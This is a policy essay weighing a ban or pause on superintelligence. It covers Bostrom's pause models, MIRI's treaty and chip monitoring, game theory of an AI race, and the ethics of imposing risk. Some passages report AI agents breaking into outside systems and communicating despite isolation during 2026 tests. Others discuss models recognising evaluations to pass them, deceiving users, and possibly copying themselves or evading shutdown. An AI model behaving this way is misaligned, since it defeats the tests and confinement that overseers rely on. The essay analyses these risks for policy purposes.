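In Bostrom's simplest model, a year of waiting raises people's life expectancy only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points, or by about 0.8 points at the actual death rate. By either standard, the company should pause for 15 months, to the end of stage 2b, and then launch at a risk of 5%. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival and put the other dangers at 0.1% a year would also wait through stage 2c. Hardly anyone would wait through stage 2d, because the risk would barely fall.

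In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause also lasts months or a few years. If the decision-maker can control how quickly the capability is developed (Phase 1) as well, it is often best to reach it sooner than companies otherwise would and pause there. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI's proposed treaty would instead stop work well before anyone could build such a system.

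The choice between them depends largely on whether the rapid progress of stages 2a and 2b would happen. Bostrom assumes it would and gives plausible reasons, but nobody has measured it. He also assumes that researchers could keep the new system confined while they studied it. If it could escape or mislead them, the months he expects to be the most useful would also be the most dangerous, and a pause at that point would come too late.

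### A policy instead of a date

Bostrom's most realistic model drops the earlier assumption that the decision-maker knows how risky the system is. When the system first exists, its risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% with equal probability, so the average is 50%. Researchers then make it safer in stages, as before, and run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

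Someone with these tests should choose a policy that specifies what to do after each possible run of results, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Under the best policy, they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A fixed pause is the same length in both cases, so it is too long for a system that keeps passing and too short for one that keeps failing. As Bostrom notes, the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

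The tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at separating tolerable risks from intolerable ones. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass barely distinguishes them.

Passing also becomes less informative if dangerous systems can recognise tests. Suppose a system that would otherwise fail can recognise half of its tests and behaves well in those. The table shows the average risk a tester should estimate after different results, ignoring safety work between tests.

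| Result | System never recognises tests | System recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 50% | 50% |
| One pass | 20% | 40% |
| Two passes | 12% | 31% |
| One failure | 80% | 80% |

A failure is equally alarming in both columns, because recognising a test can only help a system pass. The tester can therefore still trust a failure, but needs many more passes before launching the system.

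### What the events of 2026 add

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. In the OpenAI case, agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other. Some of Anthropic's agents had been told that they were in a simulation, and the company concluded that these agents had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. All the agents were far less capable than a superintelligence, so the failures weaken Bostrom's assumption that developers could safely confine one while they studied it. Several of the failures came from human mistakes in setting up the tests, which companies can fix, but similar mistakes are likely in a hurried project.

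METR also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. In October it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In November it found that an earlier report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Reassuring results soon go out of date if safety depends on limited capabilities and those capabilities are growing faster than the developer reported.

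Developers and the UK's AI Security Institute found that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This suspicion doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, so the table's right-hand column is a reason for caution about the test results, not a measure of how much they are distorted. But testers now have to show that a model would have behaved equally well without the suspicion.

These events also bear on the most promising crux from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whether an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The break-ins are partial evidence that AI has some of the necessary skills, since agents got past their restrictions, coordinated with each other and used systems they hadn't been given access to. But they did so during hacking exercises, and they didn't support themselves or resist shutdown. METR's October judgment also suggests that the most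 dangerous abilities were still missing. The question remains open, but skeptics have reason to raise their estimates a little, and concerned participants can no longer expect to be reassured by years without such evidence.

### When to lengthen a delay and when to end it

A delay is worthwhile as long as research lowers the danger faster than waiting does harm. For people who count only those alive today, research must lower the risk by more than the 0.8 percentage points a year mentioned above. People who also count future generations can accept slower progress. Halving a 10% risk in five years would meet the stricter standard, since the risk would fall by an average of one percentage point a year.

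Nobody can observe the risk directly, so a government would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the share of dangerous systems that tests catch. Researchers can estimate that share by building models with hidden flaws and giving them to testers who don't know what the flaws are. The delay should continue if testers miss most of the flaws, if models behave worse when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching, if agents keep escaping from confinement, or if methods that worked on one generation of models fail on the next.

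The case for ending the delay would be stronger if testers caught nearly all the planted flaws and if researchers correctly predicted, several times in a row, how a more capable generation would behave. That record would cover only systems short of superintelligence, so developers would also need an argument for why their methods should still work beyond human level, and outside experts would need to have tried and failed to find a serious flaw in it. The first launch would still carry some risk, which the law would have to allow.

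The research might also stall. If several years of well-funded work neither lowered the risk nor improved the tests, further waiting would have little option value. Supporters of the ban would then have to defend a permanent ban or accept the risk of developing superintelligence. A law could force that choice by setting a review date and listing the results that would extend the ban, as Berg and his colleagues did when they called for a meeting in the letter that asked for a moratorium.

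## Would a ban reduce the risk?

A ban buys time for research only if it really delays superintelligence, and it may create dangers of its own. The case for it therefore depends on the difference it would make, however high or low the total risk is:

difference = risk without the ban − risk with the ban.

The ban might hold or fail, so the second figure is an average of two cases. If q is the chance of failure,

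risk with the ban = q × (risk if it fails) + (1 − q) × (risk if it holds).

Some risk remains even if the ban holds, because enforcing it could lead to a major war or a permanent dictatorship. The table gives two people's invented estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe.

| | Pessimist about AI | Optimist about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the ban | 60% | 2% |
| Chance that the ban fails | 90% | 30% |
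| Risk if it fails | 68% | 2.5% |
| Risk if it holds | 3% | 0.2% |
| Risk with the ban | 61.5% | 0.9% |
| Difference | 1.5 points worse | 1.1 points better |

The pessimist opposes the ban because they expect it to fail and leave the work to less careful developers. The optimist thinks it would probably hold and would remove more than half of a small risk, but that reduction may still be too small to justify the ban. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a ban benefits people alive today only if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. The optimist's reduction of 1.1 points would therefore justify a ban of less than a year and a half.

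The pessimist's opposition depends on being very sure that the ban would fail. If the chance of failure were 80% instead of 90%, the ban would lower the risk by five percentage points. And if a failed ban left the risk at 60%, no worse than before, any chance of success would lower the risk. An opponent who says only that a ban would probably fail gives a reason to doubt that it is worthwhile. To argue that it would increase the danger, they must also show that a failed ban is worse than no ban.

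People's views on a ban also don't correspond to how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the Sanders–Casar bill while believing that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Kokotajlo thinks none of the default paths to superintelligence is safe, yet in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he calls a verified slowdown by the United States and China the least bad plan he knows. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo expects less advanced AI to still transform the economy during the delay.

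### How the draft agreement would work

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to make failure unlikely. Scher and colleagues think a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. The two countries would therefore run the agreement through an executive council and offer others security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, or pressure them with sanctions.

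To enforce the limits on training, governments would need to know where AI chips are. They would look for existing ones through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years or more to perform the 10²⁴ operations at which the prohibition starts. Inspectors would visit the monitored facilities to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

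The limits on research are meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be trained without permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

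Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for superintelligence research. Under a ban, governments would interview them and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

None of this would stop a country that broke the agreement openly. The other members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger steps to disrupt the project. They might have little time, because the agreement leaves existing chips in use. If governments dismantled the chips and chip factories, a country that broke away might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected that option so that people could keep using the AI they already have. They also admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, in addition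 to the economic and political drawbacks they had already acknowledged.

The treaty's drafters believed in late 2025 that its design was technically sufficient, but warned that it would become less so as AI improved. Once AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, because existing models could help find more efficient algorithms. METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest that this point may be close. A treaty signed now might therefore need more intrusive controls than the 2025 draft contains.

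### When would a state want to pause?

An agreement also needs members who would rather keep it than break it. Critics say each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that this is true only under some conditions. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

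In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −C. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of losing control. A pausing state takes no such risk. If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

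C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.

Here L is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races. The table applies both formulas to evenly matched states, for the three settings that Roussel and colleagues plot.

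| Setting | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Each should pause whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30%, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. Each state would pause if it were confident that the other would, but neither wants to pause alone.

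A state's payoff is zero when its rival wins and takes everything. A C of 1.6 therefore means that losing control is worse than being dominated by the rival, and that the difference is 1.6 times the difference between winning and being dominated. A government that expects losing control to cause extinction could easily have a C that high. But a government that considers domination almost as bad as extinction would have a C close to zero, and would race.

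Unequal strength makes a pause harder to keep. Suppose the leading state has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, with the other settings as in the first row. The leader is willing to pause as long as its rival does, but the trailing state should join only if C is above about 3.6, because racing is its best hope of catching up.

The result also depends on how the model links risk to speed. If racing carries a 1% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for a joint pause between equals rises only from 1.6 to 3.8. It rises so little because the model assumes that a safer race is also slower, which leaves less to gain by racing. If racing kept its original speed advantage at a 1% risk, the threshold would be about 38. A government that shares the skeptics' view of AI could then have good reason to race.

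The "pause" in this model is also much milder than a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the winner's payoff. The model therefore shows that self-interested states might agree to take more care, but it is less informative about whether they would give up the technology for decades. It also leaves out secret cheating and any third state, and Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder.

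They concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited now but argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence includes the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. But President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. In the model, a government that believes this has a W close to 1, the value that makes a pause hardest.

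### Evasion and military exemptions

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve work that continues out of sight. A failed ban could be worse than no ban because developers might move to countries with weaker rules or go underground, and the people who ignore a ban are likely to be less careful than those who obey it.

The worry has some historical support. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades. But the convention had no inspections, and germs are much easier to hide than thousands of power-hungry chips, a difference that supporters of a ban rely on.

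In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that satellites can't reveal what a data centre is for, since it might be streaming films or processing shopping orders. That is a good objection to satellite surveillance, but inspectors inside the building could see which chips it contained and check what they were doing. Small secret projects that depend on a better algorithm would be much harder to find.

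A national ban alone would not stop development from moving abroad. If the six-month estimate is right, an American law that no other country copied would bring a short delay and give up the American lead. According to Roll Call, people in the tech industry have made this complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and Sanders and Casar also propose export controls. The law's effect on the risk would then depend on whether the pause made an agreement with China more likely, for instance by showing that the United States was serious, or less likely, by giving China a reason to stall.

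Bostrom also worries that a ban might exempt national security work. AI research would then move from companies to the armed forces, where it would be more secret, more focused on weapons, more useful to someone planning a coup, and perhaps less competent at alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the treaties they want would forbid governments to build superintelligence too. Such treaties would formally remove the exemption, but enforcing them would require giving Chinese inspectors access to American military computers and American inspectors access to Chinese ones, which neither government has agreed to.

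### What happens when a ban ends

Chips and algorithms could keep improving while a ban prevents large training runs. When the ban ended, companies could suddenly build much more capable systems, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the ones in between. Suppose that over ten years chips of the same price became 16 times as powerful and algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year. A company with the same budget could then train a model with the equivalent of about 940,000 times as much computation (16 × 3¹⁰).

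Nearly all of that leap comes from the algorithms, so a ban that also stopped the relevant research would reduce it to a factor of 16. Governments could allow the remaining increase gradually. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one condition for lifting the restrictions, a single, cautious development project monitored by the whole world. But a gradual release works only if the ban ends as planned. If it collapsed because a member cheated or walked out, the others would have a strong reason to use all their chips at once. A ban that collapses after ten years could therefore be more dangerous than one that fails in its first month.

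### Power in the hands of the state

Enforcing a pause requires what Bostrom calls "a strong control apparatus", which he fears could push the world towards totalitarianism. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to tyranny. In If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a ban today would barely affect ordinary people's lives, because advanced AI needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity.

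The comparison with nuclear weapons is fair for data centres but weaker for research. Governments would have to track the work of thousands of scientists, and an idea is easier to conceal than a uranium plant. If the limits on research failed, enforcement would become more intrusive. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people might be able to do serious AI development on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. The danger to freedom is therefore small if the ban works well from the start, but grows if secret research undermines it.

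Scher and colleagues add that going ahead threatens freedom more than a ban would, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence. This argument assumes that people can control a superintelligence, while the main argument for a ban is that they can't. Someone who is unsure can use both arguments, but has to weight each by the probability that its assumption is true. If they think there is a 70% chance that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, the danger of a tiny ruling group applies only to the other 30%.

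### Warnings that seem to fail

A ban that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. Ignored warnings can also discredit the people who gave them if no catastrophe follows. Bostrom adds that a campaign for a ban might provoke AI companies to unite against it and sideline safety researchers, or drive some supporters to violence.

Scher and colleagues respond to the worry about timing by arguing that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. While it waits, chips would also spread, and states might build secret facilities. They suggest a staged approach that starts with transparency and measures to build trust. Little would be lost by taking these early steps if the danger turned out to be distant, so they would put less credibility at stake.

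The record so far doesn't support the fear that unheeded warnings damage credibility. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over 30,000 people signed it, but neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed. Yet Roussel and colleagues recount that in the same year leading scientists and company heads issued a joint warning, the United States issued an executive order on AI safety, and the first international summit on the subject took place. Perhaps the progress of AI offset any loss of credibility. A warning of extinction within two years might do more damage if the two years passed without a catastrophe, whereas someone who warns of a 10% risk expects no catastrophe nine times out of ten.

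Measures that prevent one of these failures can make another more likely. A national ban with a military exemption creates no world authority, but it encourages developers to move abroad and militaries to work on weapons in secret. A strict global ban prevents both, but if the authorities never lift it, development cannot resume anywhere. Bostrom describes a more limited option for a situation in which the United States and China are about equally advanced as dangerous systems approach. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. This would avoid most of the controls that a strict global ban needs, but the delay would be much shorter.

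### Building resilience instead

The main alternative to a ban is to leave development free and build resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few makers creates single points of failure, and that such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. A society with many AI systems and many layers of defence can survive the failure of any one of them.

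The point about single failures counts more against licensing than against a ban, because under a ban nobody would have a superintelligence. But the point would also apply to a ban that failed, because a secret developer would then face defenders who had been forbidden to build anything comparable. In Persuasion, Kaplan similarly argues that the best protection from malevolent AI is benevolent AI. For example, a system that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses.

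Scher and colleagues give two reasons why defence may not be enough. Some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. And even where defenders have the advantage in the long run, attackers may be ready to attack before defenders are ready to stop them. For example, an AI might be able to break into power stations before engineers have finished using AI to secure them. Superintelligence could also produce many new dangers in quick succession. If there were ten, and society had an independent 95% chance of coping with each, the chance of coping with all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

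That calculation assumes that each failure would be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny this, because they expect society to recover from failures and defences to keep up as AI spreads. Both expectations would be wrong if a single system could overpower everyone.

A ban should be compared with defences that make society more resilient, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose the risk is 10% with no policy, 6% with strong defences, and 5% with a ban and the same defences. Adding the ban then reduces the risk by one percentage point, not five, and its drawbacks should be weighed against that smaller reduction. If the defences alone would lower the risk only to 9.5%, the ban would account for 4.5 of the five points. Supporters and opponents of a ban rarely state how much they think defences alone would reduce the risk.

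### Can a law define its target?

Kaplan's most basic objection in Persuasion is that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. He considers intelligence a subjective judgment, like beauty, and knows of no test that separates superintelligence from current AI, or dangerous research from other research. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw today's most advanced systems. He thinks even "self-improvement" is vague, because programmers have for decades used programs to write other programs.

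A law can limit something inspectors can count instead of measuring intelligence, just as a speed limit avoids the need to define dangerous driving. MIRI's draft limits the number of operations in a training run, but that number is only a rough measure of danger. The limit would forbid a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, which has not threatened anyone's survival, and might permit a more efficient model that could. It also does not cover improvements that come from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, a method companies have relied on since 2024.

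The Sanders–Casar bill tries to describe the dangerous abilities, which raises Kaplan's problem again. Schlangen objects in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The "precursor" trait of automating research is not the only support for this objection. Another listed trait concerns hacking into computers, and the sponsors stated in their press release that today's models can circumvent restrictions to do this. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a developer could face them without intending to break the law.

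Casar can still be right that the bill would not pause all AI, because it could outlaw the most capable general models and leave alone the great majority of AI, such as programs that read medical scans. The evidence supports Schlangen on the narrower point about the most capable models. The break-ins of summer 2026 fit the trait about hacking, and current models' deception of users fits the one about deceiving humans. Regulators and courts might read the clauses more narrowly, but developers would have to decide what to build before they knew how the clauses would be read.

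Some supporters may welcome the breadth, because a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. But a law that covers AI already in daily use would give up more benefits, create more opponents and give more people a reason to evade it. It would also leave officials to choose which of many technical violators to prosecute. Casar's proposed "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would avoid some of these problems, but only if it defined that term. According to Schlangen, the larger bill uses the term once and doesn't define it.

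### Which effects are as uncertain as extinction?

Governments can learn some of what they need to know about a ban before adopting one. They can test whether inspectors can find chips and tell training from ordinary use, and they can measure how far Chinese models are behind American ones and how quickly algorithms improve. These findings will change over time, but researchers can check them, unlike estimates of the probability of extinction.

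The other effects of a ban are much harder to estimate. Nobody knows whether rival powers would keep an agreement for decades, whether a small group would secretly find a far more efficient algorithm, or whether a failed ban would leave developers more reckless. Forecasts of tyranny under a ban, and of society's resilience without one, are just as speculative. Arms control offers some precedents, so these questions are slightly easier to answer than whether superintelligence would cause extinction. But no treaty has ever had to suppress a technology that was as profitable as AI and became cheaper to build every year.

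Doubts about whether a ban would hold, and what would happen if it failed, can matter more than doubts about AI itself. Two people might agree that the risk is 20% without a ban and 1% with a ban that holds. One gives the ban a 30% chance of failing and thinks a failed ban would still lower the risk slightly, to 18%. The other gives it a 95% chance of failing and thinks the risk would then be 25%. On these estimates, the first person should expect a ban to lower the risk from 20% to about 6%, while the second should expect it to raise the risk to almost 24%.

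Someone might put the risk from AI at the skeptics' 0.12%. If they also think there is even a 0.2% chance that enforcing a ban would cause a war or dictatorship as bad as extinction, then by their estimates a ban would increase the total risk even if it worked perfectly. They have no better evidence for the 0.2% than for the 0.12%.

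## Who may impose the risk, or the ban, on people who disagree?

Someone who thinks a ban would prevent extinction and someone who thinks it would cause a war can't both get their way, and neither can prove the other wrong. So even if the decision is the best one available, whoever makes it owes the losing side a reason to respect it.

### A principle that applies to both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on AI partly because they think the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a version of what philosophers call public justification, the principle that people who use state power owe the people subject to it reasons the latter could accept. On this view, a government should not justify closing shops on Sundays by saying that God commands it, since citizens of other faiths can reasonably reject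 that reason. It might still close them to give workers a common day off.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses the example of a limit on releasing open AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could persuade the people and companies who benefit from such models to give them up because of a speculative risk. They set a lower standard of justification when less is at stake, so a government preparing for economic disruption, for example, doesn't have to convince every reasonable person that its forecast is right.

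Tokson objects that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate "a massive swath of current laws and regulations". Reasonable people reject speed limits, minimum wages and the rules for approving drugs. The objection succeeds against the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor word it. A weaker version requires only that a law rest on the kind of reasons everyone can recognise as proper, even if some people reach a different conclusion. A motorist who wants a higher speed limit can still see that preventing deaths is a proper reason for a lower one. A ban on superintelligence passes this test, because preventing extinction is a proper aim for any government. The government would still have to explain why it believes the danger is real, but it would not need skeptics to agree.

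The principle is about the state, so it does not directly cover AI companies. But a company that launches a superintelligence also acts on a controversial belief, that the risk is low enough, and people who reject that belief can't escape the consequences. Defenders of the company can reply that a ban threatens people with prison while a launch coerces nobody, and that liberals have always asked the side that wants to use force to justify itself. But this presumption in favour of freedom is strongest for conduct that mainly affects the person who engages in it. A landowner who stores explosives beside a school can't demand to be left alone just because he doesn't agree that they are dangerous. A state that allows the launch isn't neutral either, since its police and courts would protect the company's data centres from anyone who tried to shut them down.

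The principle counts against any company or government that acts on a contested estimate without answering to the people who bear the consequences, so it gives neither side a decisive argument.

### When may people put others at risk?

Everyone exposes other people to some risk. Driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, and a ban on all such risks would make ordinary life impossible. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be endangered by others. He argues that this right can be overridden only if the risk belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Other people may endanger me a little by driving, for example, because I may do the same to them and we all gain from having roads.

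Hansson's test is more demanding than expected value. A factory whose fumes endanger a village may produce more benefit than harm and still fail the test, because the villagers bear the danger and the shareholders, who live elsewhere, do not. With superintelligence, everyone would share the danger, but a few companies would control the system and receive the first profits. A farmer in Malawi could accept this as a fair exchange only if there were a dependable arrangement to share the benefits, such as a right to medicines developed with the system. Without one, a launch fails the test at any risk that isn't negligible. Even with such an arrangement, the farmer would need some idea of the probabilities to know whether the exchange was advantageous.

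The contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected. Whether a risky act is wrong can depend on whether people's objections are judged before the outcome is known (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post). Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Before the outcome is known, the second vaccine is better for every child. Afterwards, about a thousand children would have died, and each would have a more serious complaint than any child left with a paralysed leg by the first vaccine. Frick defends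 the ex ante view, which favours the second vaccine.

Neither view settles the case of superintelligence. Ex ante, a healthy 20-year-old can object to an early launch and a dying patient can object to a delay, because their prospects differ. They may also disagree about the probabilities, so each could reject a principle that the other's estimate would support. Ex post, if a launch killed everyone, each person would have the gravest possible complaint, but so would a patient who died during a ban from a disease that superintelligence would have cured. Scanlon lets the number of people affected break such ties, which would favour avoiding extinction. However, if a possible death counts in full however unlikely it is, flying planes is also forbidden, since a crash could kill someone on the ground. Discounting complaints by their probability avoids that result but relies again on the disputed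 probabilities.

### Häggström's taxi and the first atomic test

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's decision on whether to release GPT-5, and notes three differences. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver, unlike OpenAI, asks the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three give OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

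The higher stakes are the least convincing of these reasons, because the benefits of AI may be larger too. For a passenger with 40 years left to live, a 1% risk of death shortens expected life by about 146 days, which is 42,000 times the five minutes saved. But a passenger who was bleeding to death might well want to jump if the hospital was across the bridge. Bostrom makes the same point by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery. The injured passenger would still expect the driver to ask, especially if other people were in the car. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper. The lack of a catastrophe afterwards doesn't answer the objection, because a driver who lands the jump has still gambled with the passengers' lives.

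People have faced the possibility of destroying everything at least once before. In the 1940s, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether an explosion might set off a chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded in a report that this was very unlikely, but that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". By then the project had already tested its first bomb, in July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel with the technical report that OpenAI released alongside GPT-4. The report judged the model probably unable to copy itself and gather resources, and called for more research.

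The report on the atmosphere is dated 1946, so its last sentence doesn't prove that the physicists had the same doubts before the test. They also had a physical calculation to rely on, which AI developers lack. Still, nobody outside a secret wartime project had any say in whether to take the risk. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told her that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

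### How much risk is tolerable, and to whom?

Häggström accepts that no activity is free of risk. A one in 10³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilisation would not be worth worrying about. At one in a million, the expected death toll is 8,000, which Häggström considers a very serious but not decisive objection, because of the known problems with multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction they would accept in exchange for advanced AI. Aaronson's own is 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure for his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more.

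A 2% limit on the risk of extinction has to cover the whole development of AI. If companies applied it to each new model, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. To keep the total at 2%, each of those releases could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

A more basic problem with using anyone's Faust parameter to guide policy is that other people may have lower limits. Aaronson can accept a 2% risk for himself, but not for a neighbour whose limit is 0.01%. The same is true of people who work on AI. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10–25% in 2023. Common Dreams reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, considers the risk from present models low but gives AI more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. People with such estimates may sincerely believe that their company makes a catastrophe less likely,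 because others would build the same systems less carefully. If they are right, their work may do more good than harm, but it doesn't follow that they are entitled to decide for everyone else. Häggström also points out that explaining why companies race doesn't excuse it.

### Why nobody can ask everyone

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström draws on a 2006 paper by Hansson to explain why this rule can't simply be extended to projects that affect whole societies. If every affected person had a veto, one objector could stop any large project, and much of the technological progress that made people richer would never have happened. But if objectors can be overruled, they face a risk they haven't agreed to, so the procedure isn't informed consent.

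Vetoes would also conflict, because one person could veto the launch of superintelligence and another could veto the ban, yet one of the two has to happen. A veto works only when everybody knows what happens if nobody agrees, and that is part of what people disagree about here. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to consenting to superintelligence, and young children and future generations can't consent.

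Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent, given democratically. This would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition met. The American midterm elections of November 2026 came a little closer to meeting them. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that data centres had become prominent in major races. But voters who object to a nearby data centre may be thinking about electricity bills rather than extinction.

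An American election includes only about 4% of the people whom launching a superintelligence would endanger. This makes an American ban easier to defend than an American decision to launch. The ban would bind companies that operate under American law and let other countries make their own choice, whereas a launch would risk the lives of the other 96%. This difference disappears if the United States uses sanctions to make other countries join the ban, because it would then be deciding for them as well.

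### The old, the sick and the young

Even people who agree on the risk can have opposing interests. On Bostrom's analysis, the old, the sick and the poor gain more from an early launch, while the young gain more from a delay. In the earlier example of a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 20% to 2%, launching now gives everyone 1,120 expected years of life. A young adult with a 99% chance of surviving the decade would get about 1,370 by waiting, but an 85-year-old with a 25% chance would get about 350.

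In this example, waiting is worse for anyone whose chance of dying within the ten years is above about 19%. In rich countries, that includes most people over 65, as well as younger people who are seriously ill. They are a minority, so if everyone voted in their own interest, the majority would choose the delay and the minority would bear a very large loss. At the skeptics' starting risk of 0.12%, however, even the young adult would lose about two years by waiting, so nearly everyone would be better off with an early launch. Much of the conflict between young and old therefore depends on the disputed probability.

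A government could give extra weight to the worst off, but it would first have to decide who they are. If they are the people with the fewest years left, the old get more weight and the best launch date is earlier. If they are the people who have not yet had a full life of about 70 years, the young get more weight and the best date is considerably later. Bostrom rejects the idea that life loses its value after 70, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their answers are a good reason not to dismiss what the old would lose, but they don't show how to weigh that loss against a danger to the young.

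Majorities often pass laws that harm some people's interests. The losers accept this partly because they may win a later vote. But a failed launch of superintelligence would leave nobody alive to vote again, and an 85-year-old who loses a vote on a ten-year ban will probably die before the next one. A majority that chooses delay therefore has a particular duty to reduce the harm to people who can't wait, for instance by paying for research on their diseases and exempting specialised medical AI from the ban.

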